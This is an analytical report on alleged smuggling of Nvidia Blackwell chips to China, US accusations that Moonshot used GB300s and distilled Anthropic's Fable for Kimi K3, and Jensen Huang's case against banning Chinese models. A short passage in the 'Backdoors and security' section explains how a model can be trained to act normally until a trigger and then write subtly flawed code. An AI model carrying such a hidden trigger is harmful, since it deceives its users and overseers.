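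The servers first went legally to data centres in Southeast Asia, where Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them. After the inspections, dealers took the servers apart, got the hardware through customs under false pretences and reassembled it in China. They reportedly used eight-chip servers because these were easier to move and maintain. If the report is right, the weight of a full rack did not prevent the smuggling.

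Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had no evidence of such "phantom data centres" but followed up on any report of possible smuggling. This was more careful than Huang's statement in Taipei, because it covered only what Nvidia knew. It was also weak reassurance, since Nvidia could have checked honestly and found nothing. In the alleged scheme, the smuggling would have begun after an inspector had seen the right servers in the right building and left.

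The Decoder also cited a Reuters report that Nvidia was developing a feature to track the location of Blackwell chips. If customers switched it on, the feature would do more to detect smuggling than a single inspection.

DeepSeek had a plausible motive for going to great trouble to get Blackwells, though that doesn't show it had any. Its new model reportedly relied on sparse attention, which saves computing power by comparing each word with only some of the others, and Blackwells have hardware that speeds this up. Earlier reports also said DeepSeek had struggled with Huawei's chips.

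Nvidia declined to comment in February 2026 when a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells. The official thought the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, according to the story as carried by Arab News. The US government also believed that DeepSeek would remove technical signs that could reveal its use of American chips. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

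The official's account matches The Information's on the central point, that DeepSeek used Blackwells inside China, but the two accounts may not be independent evidence. The Information's sources were anonymous, and readers had no way to check whether the official had relied on some of the same people or documents.

This is the closest precedent for what Kratsios said about Moonshot five months later. Both times, an official of the same administration accused a leading Chinese developer of using Blackwells and of distilling American models. In Deccan Herald's version of the Reuters story, the earlier official hedged, saying the chips were "likely" part of the Inner Mongolia cluster and the model had "likely" relied on distillation. Kratsios also used "likely" when he described the purpose of Moonshot's chips.

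The claim about Moonshot differs from the one about DeepSeek in two important ways. Kratsios made it under his own name, which makes it easier to challenge and more damaging to get wrong. Part of it also concerned chips in Thailand, which Moonshot might have been able to rent, whereas the official said DeepSeek's chips were in China, where Blackwells could hardly have arrived lawfully.

### The Supermicro charges

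In the largest American case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three men connected with Supermicro, a server maker that buys Nvidia's chips, over the smuggling of about $2.5 billion of servers to China. One was Wally Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026), the defendants allegedly used a front company in Southeast Asia, swapped serial numbers with heat guns and set up dummy servers to fool auditors. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and in June the trial was set for November.

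Huang had said in Taipei that Nvidia's customers monitored themselves, but prosecutors were accusing a co-founder of one of those customers. The allegations also weaken Nvidia's separate claim about its own checks. If the dummy servers existed, they show how a company could sample data centres repeatedly and find no diversion, because counting machines or reading serial numbers from labels would not reveal it.

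The charges do not show that Nvidia knew. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) noted that a photo showed the co-founder near Huang at an Nvidia conference the week before, but heads of chip companies often appear near their customers.

On 23 March, Warren and Jim Banks, the Republican behind the GAIN AI Act, asked Lutnick to investigate whether Huang's remarks had misled officials into granting export licences. They quoted the Taipei interview. According to 3DTested, they wrote that the statements were "not simply wrong in hindsight", because reporting available at the time had contradicted them. They also wanted the Commerce Department to consider suspending licences for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China and for middlemen in Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore.

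The senators were right about the evidence available in May 2025, but it is less clear that Huang misled anyone in government. BIS has its own investigators, and federal prosecutors had brought the A100 case before Trump approved the H200, so officials did not have to rely on an interview with Huang to learn about smuggling. His words could still have given political cover to officials who already wanted to approve the sales.

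### How many chips got through

The criminal cases allow a rough estimate of the scale of smuggling. The Next Web reported that a B300 server sold for about $1 million on China's grey market, nearly double the American list price. At the list price of a little over $500,000, $2.5 billion would buy somewhat fewer than 5,000 servers, or 40,000 processors. At the $3 million that Huang quoted for a rack of 72, the same sum would buy about 60,000 processors. The number could be higher, because older servers would have cost less, and some of the goods may never have reached China. Still, if the charges are broadly true, one group of smugglers handled tens of thousands of processors. By comparison, Nvidia's licensed H200 sales to China totaled around 100,000 chips by late October 2026, according to the estimate in the previous section.

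The Singapore case was smaller, at $390 million. That would buy about 16,000 chips at the H100 price in Anthropic's submission, or fewer after paying for the rest of each server. Adding up cases like these gives a minimum at best, because the authorities catch only some smugglers, and even that total could be too high if a court later finds that the goods went to a lawful destination.

Culper Research gave a much larger figure in May 2026. It believed demand from China accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's revenue from computing products in the year to January 2026, even though Nvidia said its business there had gone to "zero" after the April 2025 restrictions. Nvidia's total revenue that year was $215.9 billion, most of it from data-centre processors, so Culper's estimate implies at least $20 billion in revenue from Chinese demand.

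Culper's total combines illegal diversion with sales through intermediaries in Southeast Asia, some of whom may have been lawfully renting computing power to Chinese customers, so it is not an estimate of smuggling alone. It also overlaps with the $19.7 billion that Nvidia openly attributed to Chinese customers that year.

Culper drew on company filings, trade records and interviews with people it did not name. Much of its documentary evidence concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company that denies diverting chips. Trade records showed that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of products in 14 months. That is less than a quarter of $20 billion, and an import into Malaysia does not show that anything went on to China. Culper stood to profit if its report pushed Nvidia's shares down. Its documents deserve much more attention than its 20% figure because other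 people can check them.

Grey-market B300s sold for nearly double the American price, which also suggests that supply was well short of what Chinese buyers wanted. If smugglers had been meeting demand, competition between them should have pushed the price down towards the American one. The Next Web attributed the high price to the crackdown, which by then included a first criminal case in Taiwan. So enforcement was probably making smuggling more expensive, though it had not stopped it.

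### The "dead end"

In May 2026 Huang said that China had "all the chips they need" and was flourishing with Huawei's products, as reported in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. He was speaking partly about China's national security needs, and he may be right about those, since an army needs far fewer chips than a company that trains leading language models. But his claim is hard to believe as a description of the Chinese market, because companies there were paying twice the American price for a B300 server.

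On 24 June, four weeks before Kratsios accused Moonshot, Huang told shareholders that anyone who tried to build a data centre from smuggled products would reach a dead end. He said advanced AI data centres were integrated systems that needed trusted hardware, software, networking and "continuing support", and Nvidia would not support or repair smuggled products. He also said that national security came first if it conflicted with a commercial opportunity.

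This was a better argument than the one about weight. A large training run needs thousands of processors working together, and parts fail so often that someone must constantly replace them. A company without a warranty must buy spares from smugglers, keep its own repair staff and accept more interruptions. That makes smuggled computing power more expensive, and it probably limits how large a cluster a company can run.

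Such a data centre is still possible. Buyers who paid nearly double for a B300 server presumably expected it to work. If the American official was right about DeepSeek, a Chinese company had already trained a major model on Blackwells that Nvidia was not supposed to be supporting.

Chinese engineers also knew Nvidia's hardware well, partly because Nvidia had taught them. Nellis (2026) reports in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* that John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, wrote in January 2026 that documents from Nvidia showed it had given DeepSeek extensive technical assistance. The account does not suggest that the help concerned smuggled chips, but engineers who learn to use one Nvidia chip efficiently can apply much of that knowledge to later ones.

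Refusing support also works only if Nvidia knows which chips to refuse. According to The Information, Nvidia or its partners had installed and tested the servers before they were smuggled. Chips that stayed in Southeast Asia would be even harder to identify. If a Chinese company secretly controlled a data centre in Thailand, the operator could keep requesting repairs and software help like any other customer, and Nvidia would have no reason to refuse until it learned who controlled the site.

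## July 2026: what the White House said and what Huang said

Huang defended Chinese AI before Kratsios made his accusation, and he was addressing the separate question of whether the US government should stop American companies from using Chinese models. His defence looked like a reply to Kratsios because both statements reached many readers on the same day, 22 July 2026, sometimes in the same article.

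The times below are for Washington, which was 12 hours behind Beijing and Taipei.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July, evening | A Moonshot executive in Beijing denies that K3 is a distilled copy of existing models |
| 21 July | Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions on television; hours later Huang speaks to Axios in Texas |
| 21 July, 10:50 p.m. | The first report of Huang's remarks on K3 that day appears in Taiwan |
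| 22 July | Axios publishes its interview with Huang |
| 22 July, 10:16 a.m. | Kratsios accuses Moonshot on X |
| 23 July | A Moonshot employee mocks the accusation |
| 27 July | Moonshot releases K3's weights; China's Commerce Ministry replies to Washington |
| 29 July, 3:20 a.m. | A second Taiwanese report has Huang again warning against a ban |

Kratsios posted his claim on X at 10:16 a.m., according to the time encoded in the post's identification number, which appears in *Moonshot Owns Secret NVIDIA GB300 Servers and Tapped Thailand's GB300 Stash* (Saleem, 2026). *Don't panic about Kimi K3* (Lee, 2026) had reported Huang's view from Dallas more than 11 hours earlier.

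### What Kratsios wrote

Kratsios accused Moonshot of misusing both Nvidia's chips and Anthropic's Fable model. He made five claims in the remarks quoted by Quartz (2026) and in The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, a Reuters report.

| Claim | Kratsios's wording | What the quoted words leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot obtained Blackwell servers | "acquired GB300-equipped servers" | How many, when, from whom and where they were |
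| It used Blackwells in Thailand | "has accessed GB300s in Thailand" | Who owned them, and whether Moonshot rented them |
| It wanted them for training | "likely to train its AI models" | Which models |
| It distilled Fable for K3 | "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model" | How much data it took, and how much K3 gained |
| It built a system to hide this | "a sophisticated internal platform" for switching between methods of access | How the government found out |

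Kratsios stated as fact that Moonshot had acquired the servers and used GB300s in Thailand. He hedged only the purpose of the chips, with the phrase "likely to train its AI models", which could describe the Thai chips alone or the acquired servers as well.

Moonshot might have wanted Blackwells to run its current model as well as to train the next one, because it was short of computing capacity. The Chinese business reporter 李 (2026) writes in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* that within 48 hours of K3's release, customers' requests were close to the limit of what Moonshot's computers could handle, and the company stopped taking new consumer subscriptions. Training is still the more natural explanation for chips it had obtained before the launch.

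The claim about acquired servers is legally more serious, because Moonshot would have needed a licence to buy them. Renting the Thai machines was probably lawful if the operator was independent. Kratsios treated all of this as a breach of export rules, but the quoted words don't include the ownership facts needed to determine whether the Thai rental was a breach.

Kratsios also seems to have softened his account of what the government knew. Saleem first wrote that the government had "solid evidence" that Moonshot had distilled Fable. He later changed this to "information" and added a note attributing the change to Kratsios's "re-characterization", though the article's web address still contains the older phrase. "Information" could mean anything from a seized server log to a tip from a rival company. The change concerned distillation, and Kratsios gave no comparable description of the basis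 for the chip claim.

The Next Web reported that Kratsios published no evidence for his claims. This does not count heavily against him, because governments often have good reasons to withhold evidence, particularly if it came from an informant or intercepted messages. But he could have given the number of servers or named the Thai data centre, either of which journalists could have checked. That week, a BIS spokesperson told Schwartz, a reporter at The Information, that the bureau was still formally investigating whether Chinese companies such as Moonshot were accessing advanced American chips.

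### How reports enlarged the chip claim

Kratsios's claim about the chips was weaker than the shorthand "Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on smuggled chips" suggests. He wrote that training was the likely purpose of the chips. He referred to Moonshot's "AI models" in general and mentioned K3 only in connection with Fable. He also wrote that Moonshot had "acquired" and "accessed" the chips, which could mean smuggling, a purchase by a foreign subsidiary, or a rental.

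Several news reports filled these gaps without saying so. Quartz opened its story by claiming that Moonshot had acquired banned chips "to build its Kimi K3 system", although it quoted the post accurately further down. Saleem wrote that Moonshot had used the Thai GB300s to train K3, and in the headline that it had used them to distil the model from Fable. Reuters reported that Moonshot had acquired GB300 servers and "had used them in Thailand", which merges two claims by treating the acquired servers as the ones in Thailand. Kratsios's wording allows for two sets of machines, with the acquired servers possibly in China.

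A week later, Tom's Hardware interpreted this differently, saying the government was accusing Moonshot of buying Blackwell systems and renting time on foreign clouds. That is a sensible guess at what Kratsios meant by "acquired" and "accessed". If it is right, he was describing a purchase that was probably illegal and a rental that was probably legal.

Moonshot may still have trained K3 on Nvidia chips including Blackwells. In late July The Information cited three people who said it had, but the claim rests on their accounts, and Kratsios had not made it.

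### The distillation accusation

Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distillation before. In February 2026 it said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used roughly 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot accounted for about 3.4 million of these, according to AI Under Heaven's *Moonshot, Revisited*. Anthropic said it had matched metadata from the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In April the State Department told American embassies to publicise what it described as widespread theft of this kind, and named Moonshot as one of the companies involved.

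Kratsios added the link between a particular American model, Fable, and a particular Chinese one, K3. Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that he presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. Researchers disagreed over whether Moonshot would have had time to use them.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, wrote on X on 23 July that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). K3 actually came out in the early hours of 17 July in Beijing, when it was still 16 July in Washington, but the gap was about as short as Xian said.

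This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Moonshot built K3 from Fable's outputs alone, because nobody trains a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch in two weeks. But Kratsios alleged only that Moonshot had distilled Fable "for the development of" K3. Developers usually finish a model by training it on a much smaller set of high-quality examples, and Moonshot could have added Fable's answers at that stage within days.

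The window may also have been longer than 15 days. Reuters reported that the US government had abruptly withdrawn Fable and another Anthropic model, Mythos, over security concerns about a month before K3's launch. If the government withdrew Fable in June, some people must have had access to it before 1 July. It is not known whether Moonshot was among them.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, examined K3 and concluded that Moonshot had trained it on data from an earlier Claude model, but not from a frontier model such as Fable 5, according to AI Under Heaven. Users also posted screenshots in which K3 identified itself as Claude. The screenshots are weaker evidence, because the web contains a lot of text written by Claude, and a model can pick up the name from that text even if nobody distilled Claude to train it.

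李 reported that Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at Moonshot's rival OpenAI, accepted that Moonshot could not have reached K3's performance by distillation, though he disliked the release for other reasons. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said on 22 July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's.

Anthropic was in the best position to support Kratsios, because it could search its records for suspicious accounts. Its policy executive Sarah Heck responded that Chinese theft of American models "creates serious national security risks". In the remark Reuters quoted, Heck did not confirm the claim about Fable and K3.

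On the public evidence, Moonshot probably did train K3 partly on Claude's outputs, but the case that it used Fable is weak. Outsiders can at least test this part of the accusation by comparing K3's answers with those of Anthropic's models, because anyone has been able to download K3 since 27 July. Bessent said officials had found "watermarks" of American models inside Chinese ones. A watermark here is a recognisable pattern in a model's output that can survive in another model trained on that output. If the government or Anthropic published the pattern, outsiders could look for it in K3.

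Officials and their critics also disagreed over whether distillation is theft. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called Moonshot's alleged conduct "a heist". AI experts quoted by Shen called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. That is a fair objection to the word "theft", but it doesn't address the fake accounts. Opening accounts under false names to get around a company's rules breaks a contract, and may be fraud, regardless of who owns the output.

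### Huang's case against a ban

Huang spoke to Axios in Fort Worth, where the Taiwanese manufacturer Wistron was opening a new phase of a plant that builds AI equipment for Nvidia. Axios presented the interview as a direct challenge to Trump officials and to the American AI companies that wanted Chinese models shut out. Two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, are Nvidia's customers.

Huang mainly argued that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese models because the models were excellent. He did not think this would ruin OpenAI or Anthropic. He said that free models would introduce more people to AI, and that many of them would later pay for a closed service that was more convenient, reliable and capable.

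The prices in the Fortune article *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) show why the American companies were less relaxed. Moonshot charged $15 for a million tokens (word fragments) of K3's output, and Anthropic charged $50 for the same amount from Fable 5. Huang's argument works as long as the closed models stay clearly better. If an open model matched them, fewer customers would pay more than three times as much for convenience.

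Ball took the opposing side, warning that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", Scientific American reported. The phrase reflects a serious worry about who pays for research. Companies spend billions of dollars on a frontier model because they expect to sell access to it, and they will spend less if a rival gives away something nearly as good a few weeks later. Huang's reply about growing the market doesn't fully address this worry, since the AI market could grow and still become less profitable for the leading companies.

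The administration was not committed to a ban. It had reportedly considered making American companies that used Chinese models guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches, which would have discouraged many companies from using them. Bessent said the administration favoured open models and objected to the theft of intellectual property, The Next Web reported. Brockman told reporters he had not been part of any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

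#### Backdoors and security

Some officials feared that China could use the models for surveillance. Huang called the idea of a "backdoor" to Beijing a misconception, saying that a company that downloads a model can customise it and run it in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the model can reach. He also argued that openness improves security because outside researchers can inspect an open model and expose its weaknesses. He added that a world relying on a single model would have a single point of failure.

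Huang was right about the simplest form of the worry, because a file of weights cannot send anyone's data to Beijing unless the software around it allows it. But on 21 July nobody could download K3, because Moonshot did not release the weights until six days later. People who used K3 that week had to use Moonshot's own service, so what they typed went to a company in Beijing.

A developer can also train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular word or situation, and then to do something harmful, such as writing code with a subtle security hole. A sandbox does not solve this harder problem, because an engineer may copy the faulty code out of it without noticing the flaw. Researchers have no reliable way to find such behaviour by inspecting the model's weights. Nobody produced evidence that Moonshot had trained K3 this way. An American model could have the same flaw, though American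 companies could more easily sue its developer.

A joint test by British and American government institutes, published on 23 July, found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than other frontier models. That made K3 less worrying as a tool for criminals, but whether its users could trust it was a separate question.

Huang applied the same reasoning to American models. He urged Anthropic to offer Mythos to everyone, although the company had restricted it because of its hacking abilities. He thought Anthropic should test such models thoroughly and fix problems quickly instead of holding them back. Huang was consistent in wanting fewer restrictions on both Anthropic and Moonshot. Loosening them would probably also increase demand for Nvidia's chips.

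#### Distillation and punishment

Huang and Kratsios took similar positions on distillation. Huang defended it but thought companies should face consequences if they violated privacy or broke contracts. Kratsios wrote in the post that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem", and objected to large-scale, covert distillation.

They differed more over how bad the misconduct was, and probably over the penalty. Bessent told Fox Business on 21 July that the government could sanction foreign models built on stolen American work. On 22 July he wrote on X that if Chinese firms' covert distillation crossed the line into theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Reuters reported this as Bessent considering both measures against Moonshot, though his sentence was conditional and referred to Chinese firms in general.

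Contract law would do little to Moonshot, because Anthropic would have to prove who was behind the fake accounts and then enforce an American judgment against a company whose staff and assets are mostly in China. This difficulty is the best argument for government sanctions, and Huang did not address it in Axios's account of the interview.

Nvidia also had a commercial reason to prefer a narrower punishment. On 27 July, five days after the accusation, developers of two open-source programs for running and training models announced that both worked with K3 from the day of its release. They had worked with teams from Moonshot and Nvidia, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). K3's unusual design broke many of the assumptions in such software, so the work almost certainly began before Kratsios's post. Nothing about it suggests that Nvidia helped Moonshot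 get restricted chips, but putting Moonshot on the Entity List could have made such cooperation much harder.

#### Cheap models and the demand for chips

Huang said the investors who sold Nvidia's shares after K3's release were repeating a mistake they had made over DeepSeek in January 2025. Fortune quoted him as saying, "Whenever there's more use, you'll have to sell a lot more NVIDIA computers."

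The argument depends on how much more people use AI when it gets cheaper. If a new model needs half as much computing power per answer and people ask for three times as many answers, demand for chips rises by half. If they ask for only one and a half times as many, demand falls by a quarter. Huang expected the first outcome, while investors briefly expected something like the second.

K3 fits Huang's argument well because it is cheap to buy but needs a lot of hardware to run. It uses only 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks, called experts, at each step, which saves a great deal of arithmetic, but the whole model still has to be held in memory. Even at half a byte per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than one processor can hold. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* said that running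 it well required GB200 or GB300 systems at $4 million to $6 million a rack. That overstates what is strictly necessary, since Moonshot itself recommended a minimum of 64 H20s, but it was still good news for Nvidia. Moonshot's suspension of new subscriptions also suggests that a popular cheap model uses up computing power quickly.

Nvidia's revenue rose by about a fifth the following quarter. This only weakly supports Huang, because customers had probably placed most of those orders before K3 came out. It does show that the release did not make demand collapse immediately.

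### Whether Huang disputed the facts

The Next Web's story described a disagreement about the remedy, though its heading for the part about Huang, "Nvidia's dissent", could suggest that he disputed the accusation. In the article, Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining banned chips and distilling Fable, and Huang wanted the United States to embrace open Chinese models instead of banning them. Someone could think both that Moonshot broke the law to get its chips and that an American start-up should be free to download the resulting model.

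The Next Web credited Huang's remarks to Fortune. Fortune's article appeared at 4:44 p.m. on 22 July, more than six hours after the post. It covered the Axios interview and the argument over a ban but didn't mention Kratsios or his accusation. Axios's account doesn't mention Moonshot's chips either, so the apparent clash came from putting two separate stories side by side.

On the facts, the two men's statements that week barely overlap.

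- Huang did not address whether Moonshot had acquired or used GB300s.
- He defended distillation in general and did not deny that Moonshot had distilled Fable.
- Kratsios, for his part, did not call for a ban on Chinese models in the quoted parts of the post, and praised open innovation.

Huang disagreed most with the people who wanted to keep Chinese models out of the United States. He also differed in emphasis from Bessent, who was threatening to punish companies while Huang wanted to keep their models available. But this disagreement was smaller than it appeared in headlines, because sanctions on Moonshot would not have stopped anyone from running a copy of K3 they already had.

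Huang had earlier said that there was no evidence of diversion and that smuggled data centres were a dead end. Both statements are in tension with what Kratsios wrote, but neither is a denial that Moonshot had smuggled hardware. Huang made the first 14 months earlier, and the second was about whether such hardware was useful. Neither covered GB300s that Moonshot might have rented in Thailand.

Nvidia did not respond when The Next Web asked for comment on the accusation. In December 2025, when DeepSeek was the subject of alleged smuggling, Nvidia had told reporters that it had no evidence of it. The silence is weak evidence about whether the new accusation was true. Kratsios had named no seller, site or serial number, so Nvidia would have struggled to check the claim quickly. A denial could have embarrassed the company if the government then published proof, and a confirmation would have given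 its critics an argument for tighter controls.

Huang returned to the subject of K3 within a week. In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns US officials about banning Chinese open-weight models*, Hess (2026) reported on 29 July that Huang had again spoken up for open models as Washington considered restrictions. As in the Axios interview, he was discussing access to the models.

News coverage between July and November 2026 turned up no direct statement by Huang or Nvidia on whether Moonshot had the chips Kratsios described, though one may exist, for example in a reply to an analyst on one of Nvidia's earnings calls in that period. The reports that presented Huang as opposing Kratsios relied on the interview of 21 July, which does not show that he disputed the accusation.

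### Moonshot's and Beijing's replies

Moonshot did not immediately answer requests for comment on Kratsios's post. Its fullest statement from those days came about a day and a half before the post, on the morning of 21 July in Beijing. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, told reporters that K3's improvement came from original work on its architecture and that the model was not a distilled copy of existing ones. He was responding to rumours already circulating about K3, though some later coverage could give the impression that he was replying to Kratsios.

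Xian did respond to the American accusations with the joke about the 15 days, but was posting on X as an employee and addressed only distillation.

The Chinese embassy in Washington gave the broadest denial. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded" and added that China respected intellectual property. Taken literally, "entirely unfounded" covers the claim about the chips too. But Liu's explanation addressed only intellectual property, and an embassy would not necessarily know what servers a private company had bought or rented.

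China gave a more considered answer on 27 July, in the Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The spokesperson said the American accusations lacked evidence and a legal basis, and pointed to the very short time between the American and Chinese releases. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard, claiming that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It threatened to take "all measures necessary" if the United States harmed China's interests, but called for more dialogue on AI.

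The ministry's spokesperson said some large American multinationals regarded distillation as a widely used technique and wanted American companies to be free to use Chinese open models. The ministry named no company, but Huang had said much the same to Axios six days earlier. The ministry also cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had asked their government not to cut off access. Huang's remarks were useful to Beijing, whatever he thought of Moonshot's conduct.

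The ministry did not mention chips. The question it chose to answer was only about distillation and sanctions, so the omission may mean little. But China also restricted imports of Blackwells, so any answer on chips would have been awkward. To defend Moonshot's use of them, the ministry might have had to explain how the company got around Chinese rules as well as American ones.

In November, Moonshot did dispute the documents behind a later Bloomberg report that the company had agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026).

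## What is known about the chips Moonshot used, July to December 2026

Moonshot probably used Blackwell chips in 2026, but the evidence is limited to a government statement, unnamed sources and a set of loan documents that Moonshot disputes. The sources and documents describe Blackwells inside China, but do not support Kratsios's more specific claims about GB300s and Thailand.

### What Moonshot disclosed

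Moonshot's model card for K3, a summary that accompanies the weights, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which K3 uses 104 billion for each token. The smaller number determines how much arithmetic K3 takes to train.

The card does not list the number of tokens in the training data or the chips Moonshot trained on. NVIDIA, which offers K3 on its website, lists the size of the text and image training data as "Undisclosed" (NVIDIA, 2026).

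Moonshot named some of the chips it used for testing. According to the card's footnotes, it ran one benchmark on H20s where the official version uses H100s, and recalibrated another for the H20. In its launch announcement of 16 July, Moonshot described a test in which K3 sped up small programs on Nvidia's H200 and on a chip from an unnamed "alternative vendor". The H20s are unsurprising, since Nvidia had sold them lawfully in China. The H200 is slightly more notable, because the first approved deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came only in August. But a test like this needs very few chips, and Moonshot could have rented them abroad.

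Moonshot's change of number format between K2.5 and K3 might also suggest that it had Blackwells in its own data centres. It stores K3's weights in MXFP4, a four-bit format that Blackwell chips can process directly and older Nvidia chips cannot. Its previous model, K2.5, used a different four-bit format, according to quochuydev in *Kimi K2.5*.

The number format is weak evidence that Moonshot used Blackwells. Moonshot adopted it only for the later stages of training, after the long first stage that takes most of the computing. Developers can also simulate a number format on chips that lack it. Moonshot gave "broad hardware compatibility" as its reason, and it had a strong incentive to suit customers who owned Blackwells. Nvidia's page for K3 lists eight GB300s as test hardware, but those were for Nvidia's own service.

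### How much computing K3 needed

A rough calculation shows how many chips Moonshot would have needed. Developers estimate the arithmetic in a training run as:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per active parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same formula and puts the part the formula leaves out, the core of the attention calculation, at about 2% of the total for that model.

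The estimate for K3 needs four assumptions.

- **Tokens.** Moonshot trained K2, K3's predecessor, on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). It reportedly used about 15 trillion more for K2.5. The estimate therefore uses 15.5 trillion as the lower figure and 30.5 trillion as the higher one.
- **Rated speed.** Dividing BIS's processing score by 16 gives a chip's speed on 16-bit numbers, in trillions of operations a second. That comes to about 150 for the H20 and 990 for the H200, which matches the H100 figure in codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. For the GB300 the estimate uses 2,500, roughly Nvidia's own rating.
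- **Real speed.** Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. The Beam run reached 21% of its chips' rated speed when it was going smoothly and 18% after counting restarts. The estimate uses 20% for every chip.
- **Time.** The run lasts 90 days.

With 104 billion active parameters, the lower token figure gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations and the higher one about 1.9 × 10²⁵. A GB300 at 20% of its rated speed performs about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a day.

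| Chip | Chip-days, 15.5 trillion tokens | Chip-days, 30.5 trillion tokens | Chips for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 224,000 | 441,000 | 2,500 to 4,900 |
| H100 or H200 | 565,000 | 1.1 million | 6,300 to 12,400 |
| H20 | 3.7 million | 7.3 million | 41,000 to 82,000 |

Another developer's plan to train a model on Blackwells suggests that the GB300 figures are about the right size. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 33 billion active parameters and a planned training run of about 70 days on 512 B200s, or 36,000 chip-days. Scaling up to K3's 104 billion active parameters gives about 113,000 chip-days, half the lower figure in the table. The Korean team may have planned for fewer tokens or expected to use its chips more efficiently.

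Training K3 on Blackwells would have been manageable. The 2,500 to 4,900 chips would fill 35 to 68 racks, or about 310 to 610 eight-chip servers. If the American charges in the Supermicro case are true, one group of smugglers handled several times that many processors.

Using only H20s would have been much harder. The assumed 20% utilization is probably too low for an H20, which has fast memory and slow arithmetic and so spends less time waiting for data. But even at 40%, Moonshot would have needed at least 20,000 H20s, networked together, for three months. That is unlikely for a start-up that was already short of chips to serve its customers.

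Moonshot could have trained K3 without Blackwells, on perhaps 6,000 to 12,000 H800s. The H800, which Nvidia sold in China until October 2023, matches the H100 in arithmetic but has slower links to other chips. A Chinese company could have owned or rented H800s without breaking American law. Moonshot could also have rented newer chips abroad. K3's size alone therefore does not show which chips Moonshot used, or give any reason to think they were banned.

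The table also omits the smaller experiments Moonshot must have run first, some of which will have failed, and the second stage of training. In that stage, Moonshot trained K3 by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Codepointer reports that this involved 51 million sandboxes, small isolated computers where K3 could try things out. Much of the computing in this stage goes into generating the attempts, which H20s do well. Moonshot could sensibly have used faster chips for the first stage and H20s for part of the second, so evidence of one chip would not rule out the other.

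Moonshot claims that K3 has about 2.5 times K2's "scaling efficiency", which might mean that Moonshot needed fewer tokens to reach the same ability. That doesn't reduce the totals in the table, which count operations regardless of how much the model learns from them.

### The July reports of Blackwells in China

The most detailed account of K3's training came from The Information in late July. As Tom's Hardware summarised it, Moonshot used two Chinese companies that had Blackwell chips in their data centres. Neither had enough for K3, so Moonshot had to find a way to connect eight-chip servers in different data centres. The Information's sources also said that Moonshot wanted more Blackwells for its next model, Kimi K4.

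The story is technically plausible. Moonshot would have needed hundreds of eight-chip servers under the estimate above, and a Chinese data centre company that relied on smugglers could easily have had fewer. Splitting a training run between sites is difficult because the chips must repeatedly combine their corrections to the weights, and a link between two buildings carries far less data than the cables inside a server. But engineers can keep a full copy of the model at each site and exchange corrections less often. This is somewhat less efficient, so Moonshot would then have needed more chips than the table suggests.

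Moonshot also had a motive to use Nvidia's chips. A researcher at a large Chinese technology company told The Information that training a frontier model on Chinese chips was difficult or impossible. The researcher said those chips were a generation or two behind Nvidia's and that buyers had to wait several months for them.

But the account relies on anonymous sources. It appeared about a week after Kratsios's post, when anyone who followed the industry had heard the accusation. Its details go well beyond what Kratsios wrote, so the sources are less likely to have been repeating his post, but they could still have been passing on industry gossip. Tom's Hardware called it "an open secret" in China that leading AI companies had Blackwells, so a rumour about Moonshot would have been easy to believe.

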